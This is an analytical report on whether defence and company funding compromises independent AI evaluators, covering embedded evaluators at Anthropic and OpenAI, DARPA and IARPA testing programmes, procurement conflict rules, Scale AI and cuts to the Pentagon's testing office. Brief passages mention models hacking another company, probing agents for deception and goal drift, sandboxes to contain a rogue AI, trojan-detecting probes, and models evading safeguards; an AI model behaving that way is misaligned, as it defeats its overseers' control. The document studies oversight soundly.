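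The comparison also shows a weakness in the framework's rule about withdrawal. Even if nobody can cancel a grant, it eventually ends, and a tester that hopes for another may be careful about what it writes in the final year. Adan and colleagues partly recognise this when they argue that short projects are a poor basis for independent evaluation and recommend funding institutions for several years at a time.

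### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI put some of these ideas into practice in 2026, starting with short visits by outside evaluators. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, according to Charnock and colleagues. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had hacked another company. Both companies announced new arrangements in the autumn. Anthropic's arrangement, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own reports, and Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

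In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and another testing organisation, Apollo Research. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Charnock and colleagues found that in the summer investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The new terms could be an improvement, depending largely on how broadly OpenAI interprets "confidential".

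Even a narrow right to redact can remove much of the evidence from a published evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

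The two companies picked their own evaluators and can stop cooperating with them, so they keep two of the four powers. Funding varies more, as METR accepts no money from AI companies while Anthropic pays Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Government funding would remove Anthropic's financial hold over the evaluator, but whether it would make the evaluator independent depends on which part of government pays and what that part wants from AI.

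The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, sets stricter terms. Companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. They should use several evaluators and let them report disagreements. Evaluators should also be protected from retaliation, including by funding they can count on after an unwelcome report. Of these conditions, assured funding would probably matter most to a small defence contractor, but few contractors have it.

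### Applying the rules to a government funder

The Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation by the companies that host them, but not from a government agency that dislikes a report and declines to renew a contract. AEF-1 has a similar gap, because its rule on control covers only the provider of the system. If the Pentagon pays a firm to test another company's model, the Pentagon is the likely user but not the provider. It could choose the firm, supply all its income and threaten to end the contract without breaking that rule.

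An evaluator whose military client dictated the scope or rewrote the results would still fail AEF-1's requirement to control both. The general duty to disclose conflicts also covers a defence contract, if the evaluator thinks the contract is relevant. But an evaluator that had worked with the military for years might honestly see no conflict, and it could overlook the contract more easily when asked about conflicts in general than when asked about defence contracts specifically.

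When the armed forces build a system themselves, however, they would be the provider, and the rule against financial control would apply to them as it does to an AI company. A firm could therefore fail AEF-1 when it tests the Air Force's own chatbot but pass when it tests a commercial one for the same officers, on the same budget and under the same pressure.

Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm that earned most of its income from the Pentagon could meet these criteria. It might even have a reason to be too harsh, because a contractor hoping for more Pentagon work might not want to publish a glowing report on a company that the Pentagon has declared a supply-chain risk. Rules against developer influence mostly guard against leniency, but a government funder could push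 an evaluator to be too lenient or too harsh.

Adan and colleagues' definition fits the problem best of those in these proposals. It requires freedom from undue influence by developers and by the organisations that provide the infrastructure for testing, and it counts funding as infrastructure. It therefore applies equally to DARPA, a ministry or a foundation. But it is part of a research framework, which doesn't include a checklist for a hospital choosing a testing firm.

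Adopting the idea would take fairly small changes to AEF-1. Its rule on control could cover anyone who provides, pays for or expects to use the system. Its checklist could include the share of the evaluator's income that comes from each of them and the contracts the evaluator is seeking. Plumbline, the invented firm that was waiting for a Phase III decision, would then have to disclose this information in the year when the pressure on it was greatest.

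Disclosure would not remove the pressure. Removing it would require the government to give up some of its powers as a customer, and a voluntary standard can't make it do so. The Forum has some leverage over the testers, because a firm that could not meet the new conditions on a military contract could not honestly say that the work complied with AEF-1. But the firm could still take the contract, the Pentagon could still use the results, and only customers who cared about the standard would treat the results differently.

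An agency can also limit its own powers, as DARPA did in AI Quantified by setting a fixed pass mark and separating theorists from testers. It could go further by committing money for a second team to repeat the tests, or by letting a panel from outside the department choose the testers. The Pentagon would give up little by taking these steps in a research programme, where it can tolerate learning that an idea has failed. It would find them harder to accept for a system that commanders were waiting to use.

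## Whether the funder decides which risks get measured

A tester that chooses its own methods and publishes whatever it finds may still study only the risks that someone will pay it to study. Critics of defence money suspect that it leaves harms to the public unmeasured, while supporters think it mostly pays for tests that nobody else would fund.

Defence money could add work, redirect existing work or leave some topics unstudied. Suppose Plumbline, the invented testing firm, has four engineers who check banks' chatbots for discrimination against borrowers, and wins an Army award to develop tests for jailbreaking. The award adds work if Plumbline hires four more engineers for the Army project, but redirects work if it moves the existing four. If no other firm then takes over the discrimination tests, that topic goes unstudied. Someone who saw only the Army contract could not tell which of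 these had happened.

### What the programmes ask teams to measure

The table compares five defence and intelligence programmes with a philanthropic one, a 2025 call for technical research from Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) that listed 21 research areas. "Yes" means the funder wants teams to measure the risk or develop tests for it. "Partly" means the funder covers only a narrow form of the risk. "Mentioned" means the funder names the risk but doesn't ask anyone to measure it.

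| Risk | AI Quantified | SABER | AI Forge | TrojAI | BENGAL | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reliability in the field | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Hidden faults | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | No | No | No | No | Dropped | No |
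| Harm to civilians in war | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Privacy | Mentioned | No | Mentioned | No | Partly | No |
| Effects on users | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

DARPA's AI Forge and Coefficient Giving both seek better interpretability, defences against attack and ways of finding planted faults. DARPA's requests are much like those a charity worried about losing control of AI might make. It asks AI Forge teams to deal with systems that learn the wrong goal in training, and to probe AI agents for deception and "goal drift". It also wants secure sandboxes, or closed environments, that could contain an AI scientist if it went rogue.

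IARPA wanted TrojAI to catch sabotage, but Reese and colleagues report that some of the programme's methods can also help find safety flaws that nobody planted, such as misleading shortcuts that models learn by themselves. Attackers may be able to exploit these flaws too.

In another TrojAI experiment, testers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect from the internal activity of 40 language models whether a trojan was active. The best probe for each trojan scored 0.935 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Alignment researchers use the same technique to look for signs of deception.

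### Who would suffer the harm

The programmes focus mainly on failures that would hurt the military or the intelligence agencies themselves. In SABER's drone exercise, Bastian measures how often the drone completes a reconnaissance or strike mission. A strike that destroyed its target but also killed bystanders would count as a success unless the mission's definition ruled that out. Mission success is a sensible measure of whether an attack on the drone's AI has worked, but an official worried about civilians would need a different measure.

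The guide to AI Forge begins by describing systems that make decisions with "life-or-death consequences" and must protect individuals' privacy. None of its 15 challenges is specifically about civilian casualties or discrimination, though one includes estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. The challenge closest to privacy is mainly about stopping agents from leaking sensitive data. The guide addresses risks to users more directly, warning that fluent but false explanations could lead people to trust a system too much.

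In its call for AI Quantified, DARPA also describes privacy leaks as a significant issue for defence and intelligence. It cites research in which simple prompts extracted training data from a model, thousands of characters at a time, and evidence that the problem gets worse as models grow. But teams pass or fail on how well they predict a model's performance, so a team could pass without measuring leaks.

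A test can still protect people its funder did not have in mind. A detector built for IARPA's example, in which a trojan makes a soldier look like a civilian, might also detect a trojan that makes a civilian look like a soldier. Discrimination is harder to detect by accident, because someone must decide to collect the data needed to compare results for different groups of people.

BENGAL included discrimination at first. IARPA's 2023 draft listed demographic bias among the kinds of bias that could mislead an analyst, and suggested using analysts' conversations with a model to find their blind spots. An analyst misled about an ethnic group might harm its members, but IARPA did not ask teams to measure that harm.

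According to IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations* (2023), a presentation for bidders, each team could receive up to $4 million for a project of its own design, so a team could have proposed to study demographic bias. Perhaps IARPA later dropped the topic because no winning team had proposed it, or because the agency's priorities had changed. Some work on bias may continue under another heading, since IARPA still mentions extracting reliable information from biased sources on its programme page. The change shows that a funder can remove a risk from its list, but it doesn't prove that anyone stopped studying that risk.

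The draft covered privacy in a similar way. Most of its suggestions were about protecting secrets, but a hospital could use two of the others. One was to make a model "unlearn" information about a particular person, and the other was to detect when a model might be prompting its user to reveal sensitive information.

The Pentagon paid to measure demographic bias when its own patients were at risk, in CDAO's test of chatbots for military medicine. The choice of which risks to measure may therefore depend more on a system's intended use than on whether the funder is military. An agency has a stronger reason to measure harm to people it is responsible for than harm to strangers.

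### Civilian funders leave gaps too

Coefficient Giving's call had no research area devoted to discrimination or personal privacy either. The funder wanted ways to prevent disasters from very capable AI, and its interest in users was mostly about models that mislead the people overseeing them.

Lawmakers have similar priorities. Kalkar and colleagues find that American laws and bills on independent verification mostly treat safety as a matter of catastrophic risk. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act, for example, would require outside assessors to check every six months that large developers are reducing such risks. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover everyday harms as well.

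*Reality Check* (2025) argues more broadly that AI evaluations can show whether a model's immediate output is accurate or contains stereotypes, but reveal little about later effects, such as changes in how people behave or what work they do. This limitation helps explain why the funders in the table all give so little attention to effects on users.

Other civilian funders have chosen to support research on discrimination. In 2019 the NSF began a programme with Amazon on fairness in AI, and each planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years. Replacing defence money with philanthropic money would not necessarily lead to more of this research, because the new donor might care only about catastrophes.

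### What happened when the Air Force let firms choose

The Air Force's small-business awards are a rare test of whether it matters who chooses the question. Before 2018, the Air Force told firms in great detail what it wanted. In one topic, it asked for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". It then began running open topics alongside these, partly because officials thought its usual suppliers were falling behind. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives some support for the officials' view. Judged by patents and citations to them, the largest defence contractors were about 15 per cent more innovative than similar firms in 1976, but at least 15 per cent less innovative by 2019.

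Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of both kinds of award in *Opening Up Military Innovation*. They focused on firms close to the award line, because better firms are more likely to win, which would make a simple comparison of winners with losers misleading. Three officials score each proposal independently, and the Air Force funds the highest-ranked proposals until the money runs out. Firms just above and just below the line are probably about equally good, so the award is the likely cause of any later difference between them.

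The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues found that winning an open award raised a firm's chance of:

- getting a Pentagon contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points;
- attracting venture capital by about 12 points;
- obtaining a patent by 8.9 points.

Conventional awards did not improve any of these outcomes, even though they were worth about $150,000 each, compared with about $50,000 for open awards. The contract figure is highly uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of award held up in most of the paper's checks.

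Open topics also attracted younger firms with fewer ties to the military, which might explain the success of those topics. To test this, the authors looked at 507 firms that had applied for a conventional award and later for an open one. Open awards still helped these firms win defence contracts. Among conventional topics, winners on broad topics produced more and better patents than winners on narrow ones, and the narrowest topics seemed to discourage patenting. Funders may therefore get less innovation when they specify exactly what they want.

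One author, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. Both therefore had some connection to the agency whose reform they were judging. But the study needed the scores of losing proposals, which the Air Force never publishes, so outsiders could not have done it without the agency's help.

### Repeat winners

Winning a conventional award did appear to improve a firm's chance of winning another SBIR award. The estimate is only weakly significant in the main sample, but it fits the complaint about "SBIR mills". About 40 per cent of conventional applicants in 2019 had won an Air Force award in the previous three years, compared with almost none of the open applicants in 2020. Open topics were still new, though, and may produce repeat winners in time.

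The National Academies view experienced firms more favourably. They found that other inventors cite patents from Pentagon SBIR work nearly three times as often as they cite the same firms' other patents. They also point out that firms with more than 50 awards are often in states with little venture capital, where they may have few other sources of money.

Both findings could be right. The National Academies compared firms that had won different numbers of awards, and good firms tend to keep winning. Howell and colleagues estimated the effect of a firm's first award, so their main results provide little evidence about the value of a fiftieth award.

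An open topic lets a firm offer the military something it already makes for banks or hospitals, so the firm has more say in what it tests. But in the Air Force study, open awards had a larger effect on defence contracts among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry, which would include many AI testers. A firm with mostly civilian customers could soon have a large military one, and may become more dependent on the Pentagon as a result.

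Patents and contracts also do not show which risks a firm studies. The increase in venture capital suggests that open awards help winning firms grow, and so may add work rather than displace it. But investors may have diverted that money from a rival, and the study did not track whether winners neglected their civilian customers.

### Lessons from physics, oceanography and machine tools

Historians have debated a similar question about physics. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman argued that military money changed the character as well as the size of American physics between 1940 and 1960. Physicists put more effort into techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, such as those behind the laser, while believing they were still choosing their own problems.

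Daniel Kevles disagreed in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), objecting that talk of distortion assumes scientists would otherwise have done some purer physics, which nobody can identify. Military agencies had also paid for basic research with no obvious use in weapons, including work with particle accelerators. His objection applies to AI evaluation too, because without defence money testers might have studied discrimination, but they might equally have built more benchmarks for AI companies.

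In *Science on a Mission* (2021), Naomi Oreskes describes how the US Navy paid for research on currents, underwater sound and the sea floor because it wanted to hide its own submarines and find the enemy's. Scientists learned a great deal about the conditions in which submarines operate, but much less about marine life. The funder's influence is easier to identify here than in AI evaluation, because oceanographers could have studied marine life instead.

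Defenders of the Navy reply that hardly anyone else would have paid for the ships and instruments. A 1977 expedition supports both sides. It had no biologists aboard, but its scientists used *Alvin*, a Navy-owned research submarine, to explore hot springs on the Pacific floor and found clams and giant worms living without sunlight. This was one of the century's major biological discoveries.

Military customers can also influence which technology an industry adopts. *The Nanotechnology R(evolution)* summarises David Noble's account of numerical control, in which coded instructions guide a machine tool. The Air Force backed this method with large, steady contracts, and manufacturers pursued them. Noble argued that they gave up promising alternatives as a result. *The Nanotechnology R(evolution)* offers Intel as a counterexample, since the military was an early customer but its preferences did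 not determine the company's future.

Intel probably differed because it found many other customers. A firm that sells chatbot tests to hundreds of banks can likewise treat the Pentagon as one client among many. A firm that tests AI for military drones has few other buyers, so the Pentagon's preferences could determine what all such firms learn to measure.

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) describes military funding of AI research as "enlistment", even when the research is basic. Gururaja, one of its authors, acknowledges that military money partly supports his other work. That money evidently did not stop him from criticising his funders, but a small firm waiting for its next contract might feel less free to do so.

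### Which effects the evidence supports

The evidence that this funding adds research is strongest where defence or intelligence agencies pay for something that others would struggle to provide. When IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, university researchers had already discovered trojans, but research on them was just beginning. IARPA paid testers to build large collections of compromised models and give them away, which few companies would have done. SABER probably adds research too, because civilian researchers rarely have access to military vehicles on which to test attacks.

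A better test would be to follow the teams that bid for TrojAI and lost. If they moved on to other subjects, IARPA's money probably paid for research that would not otherwise have been done, but it added less than it appears to have if they did much the same research with civilian grants. The same comparison would be useful for AI Quantified, whose questions about predicting a model's performance also interest civilian researchers.

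Evidence that a funder redirects people's work would have to come from what they did before and after an award. Suppose a university laboratory published ten papers a year on discrimination, won a DARPA contract and then published four. If similar laboratories that narrowly missed a contract kept publishing ten, the contract probably drew people away from the subject. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI testers.

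*The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) looks for a similar effect across countries. When military spending rose, patents increased overall, but patents for dealing with climate change seemed to be crowded out. The estimates are very uncertain, and in a smaller group of countries military spending may have reduced innovation in general. These findings make redirection plausible, but they are weak evidence about a field as unusual as AI evaluation.

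A better reason to expect redirection is the shortage of skilled people. Only a few hundred specialists evaluate the most capable models, so a firm that wins a defence contract will often have to hire from another tester or move its own staff. Plumbline's four new engineers, for example, might leave another tester to join. Over several years the money could pay to train more people, so a contract might redirect work at first and add to it later.

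It is even harder to show that defence money leaves a topic unstudied. A risk can be missing from all five programmes and still receive plenty of attention elsewhere, as the NSF's work on fairness shows. Critics would need to survey other funders and then find researchers who would have studied the neglected topic if defence work had not occupied them. The evidence on discrimination by civilian chatbots falls well short of this. A university or charity with the money can test those chatbots itself.

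The critics have a stronger case on harm to civilians from military AI. The Pentagon may measure this harm in its ordinary weapons tests, but none of the five programmes specifically calls for it. Outsiders could not easily measure it instead, because they would need the military's systems, data and permission.

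## Whether a firm can impartially test what its customers want to use

Even after a funder has chosen which risk to measure, a firm may test for it too leniently because the results could make a product it sells look bad, or because its customer strongly wants the system to pass. American procurement law has detailed rules for firms with other products or services to sell, but does little about customers who want a system to pass.

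### Three kinds of conflict

The US rules on organisational conflicts of interest, in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, aim to stop conflicting roles from biasing a contractor's judgement and to prevent unfair competition. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* points out that the rules have barely changed since the 1960s, so rulings on losing bidders' complaints provide much of the practical guidance.

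Lawyers usually sort these conflicts into three kinds, following a 1995 ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and also hears bidders' complaints. Plumbline, the invented testing firm, could run into all three:

- Plumbline has *unequal access to information* if it learns a rival's trade secrets while testing the rival's guardrails for the Army, then competes to sell the Army its own.
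- It sets *biased ground rules* if it writes the requirements for guardrails that the Army plans to buy, then bids to supply them.
- It has *impaired objectivity* if the Army hires it to test a chatbot that relies on Plumbline's guardrails.

In one example in the current text, on the government's *FAR Overhaul* page, a company that writes the performance criteria for a purchase of computer equipment should stay out of the first competition that uses them. In another, a company that develops new electronic equipment and then writes the specifications for it may supply that equipment. The government accepts the developer's head start as unavoidable, and has often paid for the development.

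This exception could matter a lot to small testing firms. If Plumbline develops a testing tool with an SBIR award and then helps the Army specify what such tools should do, it may still be able to sell the tool to the Army.

The regulation also bars an agency from hiring a firm to evaluate the firm's own bids, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. This rule might not apply to testing a chatbot that soldiers already use, since that is different from evaluating a bid. Officials must still examine each contract on its facts, and the general principle against conflicting roles covers both kinds of work.

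### Remedies and their limits

Contracting officers must look for conflicts as early as possible and deal with any serious ones before awarding the contract. The surest remedy is to avoid the conflict, usually by barring the firm from a later competition. The ban must end on a set date or after a specific event, such as the award of the first production contract.

An agency can also let the firm do both jobs under conditions, such as disclosing its other interests, giving the conflicting work to a subcontractor, or keeping two groups of staff apart. Separating staff works well against unequal access to information, because people can't exploit information they never receive. But it does little for impaired objectivity, since the testers still work for a company that would lose money if its product failed.

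If none of this is practical, the agency can waive the rules. A waiver requires a written account of the extent of the conflict and a senior official's decision that applying the rules would not be in the government's interest. The conflict remains, but there is a record of who accepted it.

Competitors do much of the enforcement of conflict-of-interest rules, because a company that loses a contract has a reason to look for the winner's conflicts and complain to GAO. But a Phase III award needs no competition, so there may be no losing bidder to complain. "Other transaction" agreements are even harder to challenge, because GAO generally won't review how an agency chose the winner.

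### The rewrite and where the rules apply

Congress ordered a revision of the conflict-of-interest rules in 2022. Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* traces the law to public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time. In January 2025 officials published a draft that would have defined the three kinds of conflict and moved the rules to another part of the regulation (Federal Register, 2025).

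But the draft would also have let agencies accept a risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). Impaired objectivity is the conflict that matters most in testing, and the change could have removed the record of who accepted the risk.

The Trump administration then began rewriting the whole regulation. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the rewrite did not adopt the January 2025 changes and left conflict policy for later. The old rules therefore survive in substance in the interim text that nearly all agencies now use and in the official code, where *Subpart 9.5* was still in force in March 2026. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules Covering 16 FAR Parts* (2026), the government formally proposed new versions of several parts on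 18 September 2026, including the one that contains the conflict rules. It took comments until 19 October and gave no date for a final version.

Subpart 9.5 applies to procurement contracts with companies and nonprofits, whatever they sell. The Pentagon usually makes SBIR awards as contracts, so the subpart normally covers them, along with Phase III contracts. An agency can also make an SBIR award as a grant, but grants and other non-procurement awards follow different conflict rules, according to an article on Mondaq. For other transaction agreements, officials have to write any equivalent protection into the agreement.

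Even where the rules apply in full, they deal mainly with a contractor's interests outside the contract. Suppose Plumbline sells only tests, and an Army office that badly wants a chatbot hires Plumbline to assess it. Plumbline has no secret information, wrote none of the requirements and has no product at stake, so a contracting officer could reasonably find no conflict, even though the same office will decide whether to renew the contract.

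### Scale AI's growing role

Scale AI, a San Francisco company known for preparing training data for AI developers, shows how a tester's other interests can grow. In February 2024 it won a one-year contract from CDAO to design a way of testing language models. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating large language models* reports that Scale and people from the Pentagon would write questions and answers on military subjects, review them in several stages and hold them back for use as tests. Scale would then run existing models on them and summarise what each model was good for.

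The main risk at this stage was biased ground rules. Scale's partners included Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, any of which might want the Pentagon to use its models. Unequal access was also a risk, because Scale would know the test questions while selling training data to companies whose models might take the test. The only safeguard in the announcement was that the Pentagon would help write and review the answers. Scale did not mention any limits on what it could sell later, though CDAO may have set some privately.

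In November 2024, Scale launched Defense Llama, a model for military users that it had adapted from Meta's Llama 3. If the Pentagon used Scale's tests to compare Defense Llama with other models, Scale would have written the tests for its own product. There is no public evidence that this happened.

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a prototype system that uses AI agents to help military staff draft plans and try them out in simulations. Microsoft and Anduril joined the team. Scale's objectivity would be in doubt if it also judged whether Thunderforge was ready for use. The testing contract was due to end about a month before Scale was chosen, so Scale may never have done both jobs at once, but the Pentagon could go on using tests that Scale had designed. According to the publicity for Thunderforge, humans would oversee the agents. This might stop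 a bad plan from going ahead, but it is no substitute for having someone other than Scale test the system.

In June 2025 Meta created a different problem by paying about $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale would now have a financial reason to favour Meta's models when comparing them with others. Subpart 9.5 sets no limit on such stakes and leaves officials to judge each case.

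Scale said that it remained independent and would keep protecting its customers' data, and Meta's lack of voting rights limits its control. Both help address unequal access to information, which matters because a rival developer would not want Meta to see its data. They do less to protect objectivity, because Scale's managers know that Meta owns nearly half the company, even if it never gives them instructions.

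In September 2025 CDAO made Scale a much larger supplier. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* reports a five-year agreement worth up to $100 million, starting with a $40.7 million project to prepare data for AI. The agreement also covers Scale's platform for testing models. A Pentagon office could therefore buy training data from Scale, use it to adapt a model on Scale's platform and then check the result with Scale's tools. Jason Droege, Wang's successor as chief executive, spoke about getting AI to operators quickly and did not address conflicts of interest.

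CDAO could have used this other transaction agreement to require an outside tester or separate staff, but neither side has announced such a term.

CDAO raised the ceiling on its agreement with Scale AI to $500 million in May 2026. In *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, Harris (2026), Scale's head of defence, attributes the increase to demand from across the armed forces. Any part of the Pentagon can now order any Scale product without a new competition, at a discount and with CDAO paying some of the cost. The products include Donovan, which helps military and intelligence staff make decisions. An office that already uses Donovan could test it cheaply and easily with Scale's own tools, while an outside tester would have to persuade that office to spend more money and time.

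Harris writes that the platform will help keep military AI "reliable, auditable, and trusted" but describes no separation between testing and sales. Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's government business, told Bloomberg Law that the contract proved the Pentagon was eager to adopt the technology (*Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). If the Pentagon is that eager, it may not look hard for conflicts of interest in its supplier.

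None of this shows that Scale has biased a test. The $500 million is a limit on orders, and Scale may never receive it. Pentagon staff can run Scale's testing software themselves and reach their own conclusions. Scale may also gain from poor results, because a developer whose model does badly might buy more training data from Scale to improve it.

CDAO could settle much of the doubt by publishing any conflict-of-interest terms it has agreed with Scale, giving the secret test questions to another organisation, and hiring someone else to assess Donovan and Meta's models. It could also have a second team rescore a sample of Scale's past tests and check whether the questions were fair.

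### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has far better data on how a sponsor's interests affect results, because researchers can compare thousands of trials with different sponsors. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely than others to report that a product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent trials had favourable results, one would expect about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored trials to have them.

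The industry studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, so a reviewer who checked only their methods would have missed much of the problem.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90 per cent of the company-sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, which led to contradictory rankings. The review pointed to design choices such as the dose of the rival drug and which patients could take part. An AI tester could similarly favour a customer by comparing its carefully tuned model with a rival on default settings,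 while reporting every score accurately.

The Cochrane figures are correlations, and companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Oostrom (2024) addressed this in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by examining psychiatric drugs that had been compared in several trials with different sponsors. The same drug still looked considerably more effective when its maker had paid for the trial. This seemed to be partly because companies left disappointing trials unpublished, and the gap narrowed as advance registration of trials became normal.

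These findings are most relevant to a firm like Scale, which could end up testing its own products or those of a major shareholder. They are much less relevant to a firm whose only tie is to the Pentagon. Governments and charities paid for many of the trials in the comparison group, so the evidence could even support using public money for testing. But a public body that funds a drug trial is rarely waiting to use the drug itself, whereas the Pentagon may have commanders waiting to use the system being tested. A closer comparison would be trials paid for by a health service that had already promised patients the treatment, but the Cochrane review does not analyse these separately.

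Applying the 27 per cent to AI would also be wrong. Drug trials usually have an agreed outcome, such as survival or a score on a symptom scale, whereas AI testers often choose their own measures. This gives AI testers more room for bias, but a second team can usually rerun a software test far more cheaply than a drug trial. The Pentagon could have testers register their plans in advance, much as DARPA fixed the pass marks for AI Quantified before hiring anyone. Someone would then have to compare the final report with the plan.

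### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

For major weapons, that job belongs to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Operational tests check whether a weapon will be useful in combat, because a weapon can meet its technical specifications and still not be useful. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office reviews their plans and independently assesses the results. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons testing, including malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam.

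On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

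Sources differ on how large the office had been. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) count authorised civilian posts, filled or not, and add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. By that measure the office lost two-thirds of its civilian posts and then regained about a quarter of those. The cyber team fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five.

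The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, although GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop. According to GAO, the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in areas where they lacked expertise. They thought this made soldiers more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

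Members of the congressional armed services committees criticised the cuts in a letter to Hegseth, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August. They gave a higher starting figure of 126 authorised civilian posts. They said the Pentagon had still not produced any analysis to justify the cuts, and asked who had calculated the $300 million saving. They also objected that the Pentagon had taken the testing office's unclassified annual reports off its website, and urged Hegseth to restore the reports and the staff.

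Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now researcher who objects to AI companies setting their own safety thresholds, connected the cuts to the Pentagon's use of commercial models. In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, she said the cuts were a sign of faster AI adoption without the testing that had been routine since the 1980s. She argued that the military had always required independent assessment of suppliers' claims. Her criticism fits Hegseth's stated wish to remove barriers to fielding, but many AI purchases are too small or too experimental to have fallen under the office's oversight.

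With fewer government testers, the Pentagon is likely to rely more on contractors. Suppose an Army programme wants an AI system that finds targets, and its supplier reports 95 per cent accuracy. A government specialist could ask for the raw data, notice that most of the images showed clear weather and demand another test. An official without that expertise would have to trust the supplier's report or pay another company to examine it.

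The effect in 2025 was more complicated because Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* notes that contractors had traditionally filled gaps in the staff's knowledge. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, but the deputy defence secretary would review the request. For about two months, staff also had trouble getting test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that works mainly for the government.

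The work may therefore pass to contractors who answer to someone other than the testing office. When the testing office hires a firm to check a weapon, the firm's customer has no stake in the weapon's success, but if the Army programme hires the same firm, the customer may have a career and a deadline that depend on the result. The firm could use the same staff and methods in both cases. GAO did not measure how much testing moved in this way, so the shift is a likely but unproven consequence of the cuts.

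Toh and Ayoub add that technology companies are gaining influence over how the Pentagon tests and oversees products they profit from. They also report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work assessing risks to civilians, so the loss of in-house expertise goes beyond one office.

Congress has pushed back a little. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the testing office to carry out its legal duties, including money for outside research centres. By June 2026 the office was analysing its workload in response to questions from Congress.

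### The October 2026 Senate bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill to help the Pentagon learn more about the commercial models it buys. Vincent reports that their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks focused more on insider threats and the theft of American technology.

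Companies would have to report their security practices, who can access a model's weights, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model once they knew it was material.

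These reports could improve independent tests. If a developer disclosed that its model had once evaded a safeguard, a tester could try to reproduce the failure in a military setting. A tester's finding of no problems would also be less convincing if the developer's own records showed repeated problems.

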